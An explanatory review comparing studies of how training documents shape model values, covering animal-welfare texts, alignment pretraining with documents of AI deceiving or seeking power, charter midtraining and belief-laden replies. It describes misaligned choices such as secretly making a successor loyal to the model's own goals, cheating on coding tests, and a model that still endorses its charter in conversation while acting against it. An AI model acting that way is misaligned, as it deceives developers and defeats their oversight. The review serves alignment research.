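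The two copies also trained on very different amounts of text. The documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the questions and answers contained 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. Elsewhere the paper puts the document set at about 3 million tokens, which would make the ratio 16 to 1. The gap is partly because training on conversations usually counts only the assistant's words. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training recipes, so the result does not show that documents teach values better per token than conversations do.

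The reported standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, because each model answered the 26 questions 30 times. As with any repeated sampling of a few questions, this precision applies only to those questions. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error for questions of this kind in general would then be:

30/√26 = 5.9 points

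On that assumption, the 95% interval for the 36-point lead runs from about 25 to 48 points. The lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but a 6-point lead could easily arise that way. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs.

A more serious problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and was the only judge. A model trained on millions of tokens of Gemini's prose probably writes more like Gemini, and language models used as judges usually give higher scores to text in their own style. This bias could also explain why Gemini's documents led to higher scores than Claude's or Grok's with the same template. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest instead that Gemini's broader training makes it better at writing such documents.

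In one published example, the judge gave credit for tone. It gave a passing mark for "epistemic humility" to an answer about whether bivalves have feelings, although it had found most of the listed signs of humility missing. It also wrote that the statistics made the answer more authoritative. The template for the documents had specified an authoritative tone and realistic statistics. Nobody has yet checked the judge's marks against those of human experts.

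The results for individual criteria are mixed too. The model trained on documents did better at giving severe harms more weight than minor ones and at acknowledging uncertainty. It did slightly worse at suggesting less harmful options and at noticing large-scale harm to animals when the question did not mention it. Those two criteria are arguably the closest to what people mean by caring about animals.

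### What remained after unrelated training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents' lead shrank by 30 points within 2,500 examples, even though this training used a quarter of the earlier learning rate. Both scores rose over the next 2,500 examples. The final tie therefore shows only that the documents no longer had an advantage over another way of teaching the same value, not that their effect had fallen to zero.

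The comparison with documents on urban density is a better test of whether any effect remained, because the control model also trained on a similar amount of Gemini's prose, produced by the same pipeline. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents still scored 10.9 points higher. With the same assumed spread between questions, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 22 points, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

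Judging by this comparison, about 2,700 documents probably made an 8-billion-weight model write more considerately about animals, and an effect of perhaps 10 points on this test remained after a small amount of further training. The 36-point lead also reflects differences in length, style and quantity of text. The model trained on the animal documents also scored higher on a small test of compassion towards people than the one trained on the urban density documents, so the change may not have been limited to animals.

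### Seven million documents on AI conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to choose such behaviour when it acts as an AI assistant. They worked on a much larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varying only the text about AI.

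The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over several prompt wordings and both orders of the options.

For 2,671 of the scenarios, language models wrote documents in which an AI made the aligned choice, averaging about 2,800 per scenario, and about as many in which it made the misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned sets each contained about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens, or 1% of a model's training text. Each scenario had roughly 2 million tokens in each set, similar to the amount that taught Llama 3.3 a false claim. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no documents written for them.

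The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training, when the prompt described the model as an AI. In the rows marked "late", the model was trained on only about 500 million tokens of the documents, mixed into the final billion tokens before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with documents: before | After | Held-out questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
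| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Negative documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Positive documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Negative documents, late | 73.5% | 47.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Positive documents, late | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.6% | 13.5% |

The positive documents lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 9% and worked about as well on the held-out questions, so the model had not just memorised the right answer to each scenario. But the held-out questions are still close to what the model read, because they have the same two-option format and cover similar risks.

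The negative documents had a much smaller effect when spread throughout training. They raised the rate to 51% on questions with documents and left it almost unchanged on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so 51% does not show a preference for misconduct. The model trained on ordinary web text also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which may have pulled its rate towards 50%. Only the models trained on the negative documents late clearly preferred the misaligned option.

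Tice and colleagues made the filtered model by using a keyword list to remove about 9% of the pretraining data. This model chose misconduct less often, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat more likely to choose it. However, adding positive documents helped far more than filtering and worked without it. In a separate test of positive text, long stories with a virtuous AI character had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices.

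Each condition had one training run, because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The published error bars cover differences between prompts, not between random seeds. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop, but it could explain gaps of a few points between rows.

### The same models after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained the models with two passes through 2.15 million conversations, then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On the questions with documents, the gap between the ordinary model and the one with positive documents narrowed from 36 points to 29, leaving about 80% of it. They then trained the models on another 1.9 million conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed roughly the same.

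Surprisingly, the model given the negative documents throughout training chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The model given the negative documents late in training still chose the misaligned option more often than the ordinary model.

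The benefit of the positive documents looks smaller when compared with other developers' models. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which did not have this special training, chose the misaligned option in 13.0% and 13.6% of cases on the questions with documents. The ordinary model's 41% is therefore a weak baseline, and the positive documents brought the rate down to about what a fuller training recipe achieves. The positive documents also did not protect against harmful finetuning. When Tice and colleagues trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of which documents they had been trained on before.

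### Why one effect faded and the other lasted

No experiment has varied all the differences between these two studies one at a time, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

The number of tokens is an obvious possible reason the effects lasted longer in one study than in the other. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, and even their late version used about a hundred times as many. Effects probably last longer when models are trained on more tokens, but neither study varied the number of tokens and compared how quickly the effects faded.

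The stage of training probably matters as well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they started from a model that had already been through post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues trained a model from scratch. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own results suggest that this is not the full explanation. When they compared documents that mention AI with documents that don't, they started from the base model, and ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced the scores.

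There is better evidence that late documents have a stronger effect at first and then lose more of it. Late positive documents reduced misaligned choices to 0.9%, but the rate rose to 14.4% after post-training. When positive documents were included throughout training, the rate rose only from 9.2% to 12.4%. Banaei and colleagues found the reverse for the text of inserted documents, so this pattern may not be general.

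The strongest evidence is about what the later training contains. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter that favours fairness over profit when assigning crews to trading ships. They then gave the model general instruction training and finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. An equivalent model trained on text about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

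The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, although in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. An audit consisting only of questions about the model's values would have missed the change. Varying the mix of examples also had more effect than varying the number of tokens about the charter, which suggests that adding more documents is weak protection against later training that contradicts them.

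Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical finetuning can adopt different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand. Documents seem to have the most influence when the finetuning examples fit more than one motive. This could explain why the effect of the positive documents about AI conduct lasted, since the post-training data was mostly about other subjects and didn't reward anything that contradicted them.

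It does not explain the fading in the animal experiment, because ordinary instruction examples do not usually argue against animal welfare. The later training may have changed the style of the answers more than the value behind them. Shorter or plainer answers would meet fewer of the judge's 13 criteria, but length and style cannot affect a choice between two options. Brazilek and Tidmarsh could test this by giving their models two-option questions about animals before and after the unrelated training.

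The method of later training also matters, but its effect differed between two studies. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that instruction training greatly reduced the animal scores, while reinforcement learning did not. With a different model, Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the model learned the task from demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

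#### From test questions to conduct

Whether an effect lasts also depends on how closely the test resembles the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work on AI conduct with a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of negative documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning-focused post-training without any safety training.

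On the original two-option questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the smaller models. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on positive documents and the copy trained on negative ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies worked as agents, for example on coding problems that could only be passed by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

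OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make questions of good conduct more prominent to the model. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than their message. The effects could also be weak because there was less training text. But the result is consistent with the results for brands, where one-sided text had little measurable effect on the larger models after post-training. It is also a reason to doubt that a model that gives better answers to scenario questions will behave better.

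### A few hundred first-person replies

Examples of how a character speaks can have broad effects in much smaller amounts. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 replies, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief.

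The test presents a situation with six possible replies, one for each belief, and records the reply to which the model assigns the highest probability per token. The main results come from 60 questions about things the training had not asked for, such as how the speaker copes with a problem or explains an event. Before training, the reply for any one belief was chosen 16.7% of the time on average. After training, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points.

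To check whether any training of this kind would have the same effect, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations. For every combination of belief and seed, the model trained on the belief chose it more often than the neutral model did. But neutral replies alone raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on that belief added only 5 to 17 points more.

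The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" as models trained on those of someone who felt capable. Almost none of the training replies contained that phrase.

These were replies in a conversation, not documents, but Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in other forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when a therapy worksheet only quoted them as examples, which is about half the shift from the model's own replies.

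Much of the shift may be a general preference for a certain kind of sentence. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's probability after the neutral instruction "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The shift also shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the prompt no longer cast the model as a person talking to a counsellor. They did not train the models further, so we don't know whether the effect would survive the 5,000 ordinary examples that erased the lead that the animal documents had produced.
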